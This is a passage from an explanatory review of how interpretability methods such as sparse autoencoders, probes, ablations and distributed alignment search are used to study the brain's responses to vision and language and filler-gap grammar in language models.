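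The result suggests that the visual cortex may represent each image with a small number of active cells. It doesn't show that the brain learns the way the program does. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, call the recent use of SAEs a "rediscovery" of this work. The main technical difference is that Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best mixture of patterns separately for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the mixture in one step.

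Probes and ablations also have older counterparts in neuroscience. Training a classifier on recordings from a group of cells to identify what an animal saw is a form of probing, and silencing a brain region to find out which behaviour fails is a form of ablation. Neuroscientists also met the problem of uninformative single units long before polysemantic neurons had a name. Hu and colleagues recount that early explanations of object recognition relied on single cells that preferred a face or a bar, and that researchers later turned to information spread across many cells. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the details of a task after leaving out every cell that was selective by itself.

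Another of their examples shows why one lesion is often not enough. During a delay before a mouse moves, a region at the front of its cortex holds a plan for the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay. Together, the two experiments showed that each side can restore the other, much as later components in a language model partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

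### Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

Neuroscientists were taking trained networks apart years before SAEs became popular. They mostly worked with recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step and can therefore remember. The activation at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and as time passes the point moves. David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a way to map this movement in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). If $F(x)$ is the speed and direction in which the network moves from the point $x$, the total speed is smallest where the following quantity is smallest:

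$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(x) \rVert^2$$

A computer searches for fixed points, where $q$ is zero, and slow points, where $q$ is nearly zero. Near such a point, a linear approximation of $F$ is accurate and shows the directions in which the network returns to the point after a small push and those in which it drifts away.

One of Sussillo and Barak's test networks received occasional brief pulses, positive or negative, on each of three inputs, and had to keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each. The network stored the eight possible combinations of signs as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them, called saddles, steered the network from one corner to another when a pulse arrived. This explains how the whole network stores and changes its memory without assigning a role to any single neuron.

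In the same year, Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used the approach to propose a hypothesis about the brain, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Recordings showed that signals for both properties reached the prefrontal cortex, so the irrelevant one was not filtered out beforehand. A recurrent network trained on the same task behaved similarly, and the researchers worked out how it ignored the irrelevant property. Evidence accumulated along a line of slow points, and the cue changed which input could push the network along that line. They proposed that the prefrontal cortex selects and accumulates evidence in a single process.

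The network's activity resembled the monkeys', which supports the hypothesis but does not prove it, because other networks might solve the same task differently. The study is still a good example for later work because the researchers extracted a mechanism that neuroscientists could test in a brain, whereas an SAE feature is usually only a label for what a model responds to.

### An SAE inside a model of mouse vision

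*Beyond Black Boxes* is a study of POYO+, a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing and doing from recordings of its visual cortex. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) describe their aim as a "mechanistic dissection" that could check whether the model's inferences fit what biologists know about the brain, or lead to "discovering novel structure outright".

POYO+ was trained on the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings from 256 mice. The mice carried a gene that made certain neurons glow when active, and microscopes recorded the glow while the mice watched patterns and films. The researchers placed a top-k SAE between the model's last attention layer and the linear layer that produces its predictions. The SAE expanded 64 numbers into 192 features, kept 20 of them for each input, and captured 88.5% of the variance in the activations.

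They tested the model on recordings from the mice's primary visual cortex, made while the mice watched stripes drift in one of eight directions at one of five speeds (strictly, temporal frequencies). Without the SAE, POYO+ identified the direction about 45% of the time, and the speed about as often. With the SAE, accuracy on each fell by about five percentage points, still well above chance (12.5% for direction and 20% for speed). The model's predictions of the mouse's running speed also got slightly worse, explaining about 52% of the variation instead of 57%. These losses are small enough for the SAE to be a fair guide to the model, although it misses some of the information POYO+ uses.

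The features responded more selectively than the original activations, but a typical feature still did not single out one combination of direction and speed. It responded strongly to 16 of the 40 combinations, compared with 36 for a typical neuron in the original layer. The researchers built these response maps from the directions and speeds that the model predicted, not the ones that the mouse saw. Since the predictions were wrong more than half the time, the maps are better evidence about POYO+ than about the mouse.

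Some features were associated with the type of neuron recorded, which POYO+ had not been trained to predict. Freeman and colleagues focused on two types of inhibitory neuron, VIP and SST. Biologists already knew that VIP neurons are more sensitive than SST neurons to the direction of movement. Consistent with this, across eight separately trained SAEs, the features associated with VIP neurons had more and larger negative weights for predicting direction than those associated with SST neurons. Repeating the analysis is valuable because individual features can change when an SAE is retrained on the same model, according to evidence cited by Hu and colleagues.

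The researchers then set selected features to zero. Removing the features for stripes at 0 degrees sharply reduced accuracy for that direction and had little effect on the others, and this held across 12 SAEs. This directly tests what the model uses, because direction is one of its outputs. In the second experiment, removing the features associated with SST neurons reduced a separate classifier's accuracy in recognising SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56, but did not significantly change its accuracy for VIP recordings.

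The second result is weaker evidence. The researchers chose those features because they helped a classifier recognise SST recordings, so removing them was likely to make recognition harder. The experiment locates the information but does not show that POYO+ uses it to predict anything. The classifier might also be relying on something other than cell type, because the recordings for each type come from different mice. Any other difference between the groups or their recording sessions could help it, just as hospital equipment helped the pneumonia model. Freeman and colleagues point to another limitation, that removing the SST features did not abolish recognition, partly because some features carried information about both types.

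They compare the procedure to "classical lesion experiments in neuroscience, but applied in silico". The comparison fits the model, but a lesion in POYO+ damages a program that decodes recordings from the cortex, not the cortex itself. Zeroing a feature can show which information in the recordings helps identify a direction. To learn how the mouse's brain uses that information, neuroscientists would still need to silence cells in a mouse.

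Researchers have begun to ask similar questions of models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) examines three such models on five clinical tasks, including depression, stress and sleep. It tests whether the models have learned 63 measures that EEG researchers already calculate by hand, such as the power of the signal in different frequency bands. This helps check claims of discovery, because researchers can't learn anything new from a model that has only relearned those measures. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) applies SAEs to an EEG model and alters existing recordings to study how the model responds. It makes no clinical or diagnostic claims.

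### Matching vision models to the brain

The second route starts with a model that has never received brain data. Researchers show the same pictures to people in a scanner and to the model, then look for features whose activity rises and falls with the brain's response. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons, and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels.

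Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models. For each voxel, they found the single feature whose response to the photographs was most similar, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. The highest score for any voxel, which the abstract reports, was 0.76, but the average was much lower. For comparison, they also trained an encoder for each model to predict each voxel from the model's activations.

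| Vision model | Best single SAE feature, average over voxels | Trained encoder, average over voxels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| CLIP (ResNet) | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| MAE | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.242 |
| Best of the six for each voxel | 0.243 | 0.337 |

A similarity of 0.24 means that a feature accounts for about 6% of the variation in a voxel's response. Some of the remaining variation is scanner noise, which no model could predict. Choosing the best of many features inflates the similarity only slightly. With about 9,000 photographs, the best of the roughly 147,000 features in a 12-layer model would reach only about 0.05 if none were related to the voxel.

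It is harder to say what the similarity consists of. A voxel and a feature could both follow something as simple as a photograph's brightness or contrast, so a comparison with such measures, or with an untrained network, would be informative. Mao and colleagues also calculated the feature values without the ReLU step, so the values were weighted sums of the layer's activations and no longer sparse. The scores therefore don't show that a sparse code matches the brain better than a dense one.

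The matches make sense where a brain region's function is known. The features most similar to a region that prefers faces responded to pictures of faces, and the features most similar to regions that prefer places, bodies, words and food responded to pictures of those things. Earlier layers of the models matched the first stages of visual processing, and later layers mostly matched the later stages. The models scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on a measure of this ordering, but a model can score high without any such ordering, because the measure compares two lists of positive numbers without subtracting their averages. If half the voxels belonged to later stages, a model in which every voxel matched the same layer would still score about 0.71.

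Mao and colleagues mainly want to use the brain to explain the models, arguing that "we understand the brain much better than DNNs" (deep neural networks). Many neuroscientists hope to do the reverse. For either purpose, a low similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that the features differ. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that two networks with the same features can look different if they pack those features into their neurons differently. When the researchers compared SAE features instead of neurons, the measured similarity rose, first in toy models and then in the deeper layers of larger networks.

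### Language models and the brain's response to sentences

Researchers have used language models to predict brain responses for several years, and the results looked impressive. In the most cited study, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variation in one data set. Even untrained models predicted responses surprisingly well, which the team took as a hint that the transformer design itself resembles the brain.

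Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis on the same three data sets and found a flaw in how it divided the data. A brain's response at one moment resembles its response a moment later, whatever the person is reading. If the training and test sets contain sentences from the same passage, a model can score well by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. The researchers built a model that did only this, with no information about language, and it predicted brain responses as well as GPT-2 XL or better. In the data set with the most participants, it accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT-2 XL had explained.

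When Hadidi and colleagues kept whole passages out of training, the empty model's score fell to zero, by design. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero, so language models do contain some information about the brain's response to language. Sentence position within a passage and word rate fully explained the scores of untrained models. The choice of split also reversed which layers of GPT-2 XL looked most like the brain in two of the three data sets. The researchers stress that many studies avoid these mistakes, and call their aim "a course correction towards caution".

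In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used about six hours of fMRI from each of eight people listening to stories, and tested predictions on whole stories held out of training. Activations from the best layers of GPT-2 XL predicted the brain's response with a correlation of 0.310. GPT-4 sorted the SAE features into types, and people checked a sample. The features for meaning alone reached a correlation of 0.285, significantly better than random sets of features with the same total variance. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct reached only 0.031.

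Guo and colleagues also specified in advance where in the brain different kinds of meaning should appear, based on three earlier bodies of neuroscience research. For example, features for emotion should best predict activity in the front of the temporal lobe and part of the prefrontal cortex. The observed pattern matched the prediction fairly well (rank correlation 0.72). Predicting the pattern first makes it harder to find a match by choosing categories that happen to fit. But the prediction came from existing maps of the brain, so the result confirms those maps without extending them.

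Lepori and colleagues used data from eight people who each heard 200 unconnected sentences three times, in a scanner strong enough to measure small areas reliably. They took features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They also included surprisal in every prediction, a measure that is high when a sentence's words are hard to guess from the words before them. Because surprisal is a known sign that a sentence is hard to process, including it addresses a common complaint that such studies only relate "one black box" to another.

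About 18 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features predicted a typical voxel's response about as well as the model's full activations did, and both did better than a control that used features from the wrong sentences. The features added nothing beyond surprisal for voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but they improved predictions for voxels that distinguish abstract from concrete meanings. For instance, a feature for descriptions of places predicted a weaker response in 156 of the 160 voxels that respond more strongly to abstract sentences.

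One of the most widely used features is active on the first token of a sentence. The researchers averaged each feature over a sentence's tokens, so this feature's value depends on how many tokens the sentence has. All the sentences had the same number of words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens. The feature was therefore probably a rough measure of how many rare words a sentence has, which a person could count without a language model.

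To check how stable the features were, Lepori and colleagues divided the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each half. A given feature was selected for a similar number of voxels in both, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 for the two types of voxel. But for any one voxel, the two selections shared only about a fifth of their features. The evidence about what a group of voxels responds to is therefore much better than the evidence about any single voxel.

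Their most interesting result concerns voxels that responded reliably to language but that earlier work could not explain. The features predicted most of these badly, with an average score of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is as good as the noise allows. But in one group of 32 voxels, the features that predicted one voxel also predicted the others. These features concerned people, including their relationships, emotions and actions. The researchers then searched 1,490 more unexplained voxels for the same ten features, without using the voxels' locations. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 matching voxels lay in a region beside the left temporal lobe that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts. The features predicted another 86 voxels well but in a different way, and only 20 of those lay in that region.

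Agreement with an anatomical map that the search did not use is stronger evidence than a plausible label, and it gives neuroscientists something to follow up. Lepori and colleagues present the link as suggestive because they did not run the standard test that locates this reasoning region in each person, and because the pattern did not appear clearly in three participants. They hope such work will show "how linguistic meaning is represented in individual brains".

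Their SAE learned its 32,000 features in groups, from the most general to the most specific, and the first 128 predicted brain activity better than all the others combined. They see this as a sign that brains and language models organise language in partly similar ways. However, they point out that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and averaging over so many cells would hide specific features even if the brain had them.

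### Does good prediction show a shared mechanism?

*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains that a model that predicts brain activity badly does not work like the brain, but a model that predicts it well may still work differently. For example, features from a model trained to guess the next word predict the brain's response to language. This does not show that the brain is also guessing the next word, because the features could succeed by containing general information about meaning. Similarly, *Linguistics and human brain* notes that word frequencies could predict brain activity that comes from working out grammar.

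The best reply to this objection is to claim less. Lepori and colleagues argue that they need features only as an interpretable vocabulary for describing what a voxel responds to, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses those features as their labels suggest, or whether the brain computes them the same way. This is reasonable for their finding about people-related voxels, but their claim that brains and models organise language similarly still needs evidence that answers the objection.

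A different objection applies even to a perfect model of a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. Jonas and Kording treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as behaviours.

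Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether it could still run three video games. Somewhat under half of the removals made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. Others stopped only one game. Each of these transistors helps carry out a simple step, such as adding two digits, that only that game happened to depend on, but a brain study might have named one "the Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the screen, looked for correlations between transistors, and reduced the activity of the whole chip to a few patterns. Every method found structure, some of it related to real signals such as the chip's clock, but none explained how the chip processes information.

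Researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, as supporters of interpretability often reply. This advantage is real, but it was not enough for Jonas and Kording, whose analyses of a simulated chip failed even though they recorded every transistor and removed each one cleanly. Their study also shows why removing a feature might damage only one prediction even if the feature does a more general job, as could be the case for the 0-degree features in POYO+.

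The microprocessor study lacked a hypothesis about the computation. An engineer would guess that a group of transistors adds two numbers, then test the guess by feeding in new numbers and checking the sum. Activation patching allows the same kind of test in a network, and Sussillo and Barak's work on the three switches shows that a full account of a network's computation is sometimes possible. Researchers can use networks with a known solution to find out which methods recover it before they trust those methods on a model of the brain.

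A test in the brain itself is still necessary, and language models can help design one. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to find sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response in the brain's language regions, then scanned new participants as they read them. The responses changed in the predicted directions. Lepori and colleagues suggest doing the same for groups of voxels with an interpretable feature profile. Sentences chosen to raise the people-related features should then raise activity in the voxels whose activity those features predicted.

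## Testing linguistic hypotheses inside language models

Linguists can examine the inside of a language model to find out how it handles a grammatical pattern, much as neuroscientists do with models of vision. A good test case is the filler-gap dependency. In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy" but comes at the front of the sentence, whereas English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call the displaced word or phrase the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Relative clauses also link a filler to a gap ("the coat that she bought"), as does topicalisation, which puts a phrase at the front to make it the topic ("This coat, she bought"). Many words can separate a filler from its gap, so a program that only counts short runs of neighbouring words cannot keep track of the link.

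Linguists disagree over how much these constructions have in common. Many theories since the 1970s have held that a single abstract mechanism underlies them all, and adults process several of them in similar ways. But each construction also has quirks. A main-clause question puts "did" before the subject, but topicalisation does not. Speakers topicalise a phrase because of what the conversation is about, whereas a relative clause puts its filler first regardless of context. Linguists who give these quirks more weight expect the constructions to behave differently.

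Researchers first looked for evidence in the probabilities that language models assign to words. A model that has learned the dependency should assign a lower probability to "Did the teacher like?" than to "Who did the teacher like?", and models trained on English mostly do. The evidence for a shared mechanism was mixed. Howitt and colleagues gave recurrent networks extra training sentences of one construction and found that the networks did not improve on the others. Probabilities alone can't show whether the constructions share a mechanism, because a model could produce the same probabilities with a single mechanism or with a separate one for each construction.

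### Distributed alignment search

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, to study the models' internals. DAS starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes. Here the variable is whether the sentence so far contains a filler that still needs a gap. The researcher then writes pairs of sentences that differ in this variable and in little else, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The model should predict a full stop after the first, which can end there, and a word such as "him" after the second, which still needs an object.

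If the hypothesis is right, some direction in the model's activations should carry the variable. DAS looks for a direction $a$, of length one, along which it can swap the value from one sentence into the other. Suppose $b$ is the activation at some word in the base sentence (the one without a filler) and $s$ is the activation at the same place in the source sentence (the one with a filler). The intervention replaces $b$ with

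$$b' = b + \big(s \cdot a - b \cdot a\big)\,a$$

For example, take the direction $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base activation $b = (1, 2)$ and the source activation $s = (4, 1)$. The base has a value of 2.2 along $a$ and the source has 3.2, so the intervention adds $(3.2 - 2.2)a$ to the base and gives $(1.6, 2.8)$. The new activation has the source's value along $a$ and keeps the base's value in the perpendicular direction. Activation patching would have replaced both values, so DAS tests a much more specific claim about where the variable is.

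A program learns the direction $a$ by running the intervention on training pairs and adjusting $a$ until the model, with its own weights frozen, predicts the source sentence's next word in the middle of the base sentence. Boguraev and colleagues trained on 200 sentences and their partners, and repeated this at every layer and every word position from the filler onwards. They then tested each direction on sentences not used to train it.

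Their score measures how far the intervention moves the prediction from the base word (such as "him") towards the source word (such as a full stop):

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{base word})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{source word})} + \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{source word})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{base word})}$$

If "him" is four times as likely as a full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is three times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 12. The score is the natural logarithm of that factor, or about 2.5. A score of zero means no effect, and a score of 8 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 3,000. For each position, the researchers report the best score at any layer.

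A high score on the construction used to train DAS is only modest evidence, because the training searched for a direction with exactly that effect. Transfer to another construction is a better test. If a direction learned from clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") also changes the model's predictions for questions, the model must represent something that the two constructions share.

### Seven constructions in one family of models

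Boguraev and colleagues applied DAS to three models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They generated the sentences from templates for seven constructions, and estimated how common each construction is from 16,622 English sentences from the web. The results were similar at all three model sizes.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count in the web sentences |
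|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was… | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 (with "wonder") |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | 308 (with "know") |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
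| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

In the first experiment they trained DAS on six of the seven constructions and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each in turn. The directions transferred, with a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on two controls at every word position in single-clause sentences.

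One control was the agreement of a verb with a distant subject ("The boys that the man liked are"), which also spans several words but involves no gap. The other compared verbs that take an object with verbs that do not, such as "liked" and "ran". It guards against a direction that only makes a full stop more likely and "him" less likely, since such a direction would also work on "ran". But these sentences do not differ in any relevant way before the verb, so a swap at an earlier word has nothing to carry over, and the control is a real test only at the verb.

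The interpretation of transfer also depends on where in the sentence it occurs. In the researchers' regression, the average score was about 9 at the verb and about 2 at the filler. By the time the model reaches the verb, every construction could have produced a common signal meaning roughly "no object needed here", even if the model had processed the earlier words differently in each. Transfer also occurred at the filler, which is better evidence that the model treats the constructions alike from the start, but it was much weaker there.

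### Animacy and frequency

Transfer was stronger when the training and test sentences matched in animacy (whether the filler is a living thing), even within one construction. Most accounts of filler-gap dependencies give animacy no role. At the verb, matching animacy raised the score by about 4.3 on average, while including the test construction in the training set made no significant difference.

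Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people are more likely to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered if some of the words repeat. The simplest explanation may be the change in vocabulary. In the templates, changing the animacy also changes "who" to "what", "liked" to "built" and "him" to "it", so a direction trained to make "him" less likely might affect "it" less. Separating the effects of animacy and vocabulary would require sentences in which the animacy changes but the critical words stay the same.

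In a second experiment, the researchers trained DAS on one construction at a time and built a network showing which constructions transferred to which others. They expected common constructions to be good sources of transfer and rare ones to be good recipients, reasoning that the model learns a robust mechanism for frequent patterns and reuses it for rarer ones. The results fit this loosely, with rarer constructions tending to receive more transfer and more common ones tending to provide slightly more.

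There were two exceptions. Topicalisation is very rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions but provided little. Boguraev and colleagues' explanation is that both differ linguistically from the others. Topicalisation is the only construction with a whole phrase as its filler, and relative clauses are the only ones that sit inside a noun phrase. In the researchers' regression, transfer was stronger between constructions that shared such properties, which supports the general idea that similarity matters.

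This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the exceptions were known, and the data are limited. There are only seven constructions, two of which share a frequency count, and the counts for pseudoclefts and topicalisation are based on six sentences each. The web sentences are only a proxy for Pythia's training text. A construction might also look like a good recipient just because its predictions are easy to change.

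The third experiment applied directions learned from single-clause sentences to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", where nothing in the sentence yet shows that a second clause is coming. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually until the last verb. A linguist who thinks of clauses as identical modules would expect the mechanism to carry over, but Boguraev and colleagues conclude that it does so only weakly. The drop may partly reflect the verbs, because the training sentences contained no verbs that take a whole clause, as "said" does.

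The experiments are good evidence that Pythia represents something common to the seven constructions. They do less to decide between linguistic theories, since many of those theories predicted shared structure. The new suggestion is that the amount of sharing depends on frequency, the type of filler and the surrounding clause. Boguraev and colleagues note that either the model has learned the human pattern imperfectly or the pattern is fuzzy in people too. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only English sentences built from templates.

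### A model with a child's ration of words

Pythia learned from far more words than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, therefore repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller model from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. The model's training data are about 100 million words of conversation, speech to children, television subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, meant to match what an English speaker has heard by about age 12. The organisers also released copies of the model from earlier in training, so Desai and Nair could see when the shared structure appears.

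They used only main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, and topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. The score was about 0.8 after a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 3 after ten million. It passed 8, which they count as a strong effect, only after about 50 million. With the full training data, the scores were:

| DAS trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
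|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions transferred between the constructions, but they worked better on the one they came from. As in Pythia, matching animacy helped.

Desai and Nair expected questions to transfer better to topicalisation than the reverse, because questions are much more common, but they found the opposite throughout training. They suggest that the model may develop a representation specific to questions, while what it learns about topicalisation has to be more general. The result is less surprising given Boguraev and colleagues' finding that topicalisation receives little transfer despite its rarity. The asymmetry disappeared when Desai and Nair tested copies of the model that had trained for longer, up to a billion tokens.

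Desai and Nair's main conclusion is that children must have some built-in, language-specific bias, because they show signs of understanding filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, and a learner that only predicts the next word needs far more language than they have heard by then. The comparison is rough. If 100 million words correspond to 12 years at a steady rate, an 18-month-old has heard about 12 million, and at that point the model's score is only a little above 3. The model reaches a strong effect at the equivalent of about age six, which is well behind the toddlers but not so far behind children of three to five, the age at which they master the finer constraints. No one knows what DAS score would correspond to a toddler's understanding. If a model learns slowly, something is missing from its training or design, which could be a linguistic bias but could also be the sights, sounds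 and conversations that children have.

### Grammar in more than one language

Because English alone is a poor basis for claims about language in general, researchers can also test whether a model uses the same grammatical category across languages. In a 2021 study, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT to tell the subject of a verb from its object, then applied them to other languages. The interesting cases were the subjects of verbs with no object, as in "the dog slept". English treats "the dog" here like any other subject, but Basque marks it like the object of a verb such as "see". How the probes classified these nouns reflected the type of language they were trained on, even when they were tested on a different one. The model thus seems to represent subjects in a partly shared format while also encoding differences in how languages group subjects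 and objects.

Subjecthood was also a matter of degree. The subjects of passive verbs and of verbs without an object counted as less typical subjects than those of active verbs with an object. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, see this as support for linguists who have long argued that grammatical categories have fuzzy boundaries. Probes can only show that this information is decodable.

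Language models have also failed in other languages. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson tested models from 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Icelandic children master the pattern after hearing perhaps 20 million words, whereas the largest online collection of Icelandic text has about 2.6 billion. If a model has not learned a pattern, researchers can learn little about how the pattern works by searching the model's activations.

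### Do language models tell linguists anything?

The Icelandic result is part of a larger argument about whether language models matter to linguistics. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article together with 25 commentaries. Futrell and Mahowald take a position between linguists who dismiss language models as irrelevant and engineers who think the models have made linguistic theory obsolete. They accept that a language model is not a theory of language. But for decades many linguists claimed that no learner could acquire grammar from the statistics of sentences without strong innate restrictions, and the models have learned a good deal of grammar.

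Cao and Yamins proposed a reason to expect models and brains to resemble each other. They suggested that when a problem is hard enough, with many competing demands, only a few solutions will work, so different systems are likely to arrive at similar ones. For example, there are dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, but there may be few ways to learn and use a language.

Futrell and Mahowald imagine an unrealistically clean discovery to explain what interpretability could add. Some grammatical rules depend on c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure. In their example, a single neuron in a model is positive whenever one word c-commands another and negative otherwise. Linguists could conclude that c-command is useful for predicting English and that a learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge of language. They could also check whether rival relations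 were equally prominent, and they would have a working example of how a network of simple units can represent c-command. If they found no such neuron, they would learn much less, because they might have used the wrong method, the model might not need c-command even though people do, or people might not need it either.

Capone and Lenci argue in a commentary that linguists cannot derive a theory from a model, because they must define a category before they can look for it there. This is true of DAS, which needs a hypothesised variable, so nobody would have discovered fillers and gaps by running it. Capone and Lenci still accept using models to evaluate theories that linguists develop independently, and the filler-gap studies are a good example of this. DAS can also reveal effects that the original hypothesis did not include, such as that of animacy.

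Other commentators object that explaining language takes more than predicting it. Culbertson, Kirby and Smith describe experiments in which people learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next group. When participants only learn and reproduce the language, it shrinks until it is easy to learn but useless for communication. It develops a structure like that of real languages only when participants also have to communicate with it. On this view, a language model picks up structure that speakers created for their own purposes, and studying the model won't explain why that structure exists. The objection limits claims about the origin of grammar but doesn't affect the narrower question of how a system could represent an existing grammar.

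Whether models learn like children is more contentious. Bunzeck, Zarrieß, Hartmann and Lieven cite a study of Finnish and Polish in which children produced "I" forms of verbs earlier and more accurately than "you" forms, although they heard the "you" forms very often. A computational model followed the frequencies instead. Children talk about themselves because they have something to say, which text statistics do not capture. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models need vastly more language than children. They argue that this does not point to innate grammar, because building grammatical structure into networks has made them only somewhat more efficient. They also argue that what a model eventually learns can be informative even if it took a different route. Desai and Nair draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. Neither side has a model that learns as quickly as a child.

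A related dispute concerns "impossible" languages, which break the rules that all human languages seem to follow. If humans have innate linguistic biases that models lack, models should learn such languages as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment they co-authored, in which a model learned English faster than several scrambled versions of it. Bowers and Mitchell reply that one of the two clearly harder versions shuffled words randomly and the other used a different arbitrary word order for each sentence length. The model learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. If they are right, finding a human-like structure inside a model shows only that the structure is present in the training text, not that models and people share a disposition to learn it. The transfer results in Pythia are compatible with either view.

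The last objection is that text is a poor substitute for speech. De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema point out that writing already divides the stream of sound into words and letters, which every child has to learn to do. It also leaves out intonation, which shows whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" asks for a choice or for a yes or no. They would rather study models trained on recordings. Many of these models learned from fewer than 1,000 hours of speech, and probes have found units such as speech sounds and words in them, although the recordings were unlabelled. Most languages and dialects are rarely or never written down, so speech models could also reduce the bias towards English. Filler-gap studies could in principle use speech models too, but the one-word contrasts that DAS needs are harder to line up in sound than in text.

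### What a theory can gain

Finding a structure inside a model supports at least the claim that a learner can acquire it from text. This weakens arguments that the structure must be innate because no learner could extract it from the evidence. Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, thinks language models have settled this for grammar in general by showing that a learner can acquire a productive grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. The argument is weaker when the model was trained on far more language than a child could hear, which is why the timing in Desai and Nair's study matters.

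A result from inside a model can also suggest a new way to group constructions. In Pythia, pseudoclefts group with questions but relative clauses do not. A linguist could test this grouping on people with a priming experiment, measuring whether those who have just read a question process a pseudocleft more easily than a topicalised sentence. The animacy findings suggest a similar experiment. Neither Boguraev and colleagues nor Desai and Nair tested their findings on people.

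Futrell and Mahowald cite Lakretz and colleagues (2021) as a case in which examining the inside of a network led to correct new predictions about people. Lakretz and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained only to predict the next word. A very small set of its units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. From this mechanism, they predicted that the network would fail when one long-distance agreement sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and not with the nearer "cabinets".

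They then asked people to spot agreement errors in sentences of this kind. People's mistakes closely resembled the network's, and both had trouble with the inner verb, but people did better than chance on it while the network did worse than chance. The mechanism correctly predicted where people would struggle but overestimated how badly, so people must have some way of handling these sentences that the network lacks.

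## Checking whether a predictive model has learned a physical law

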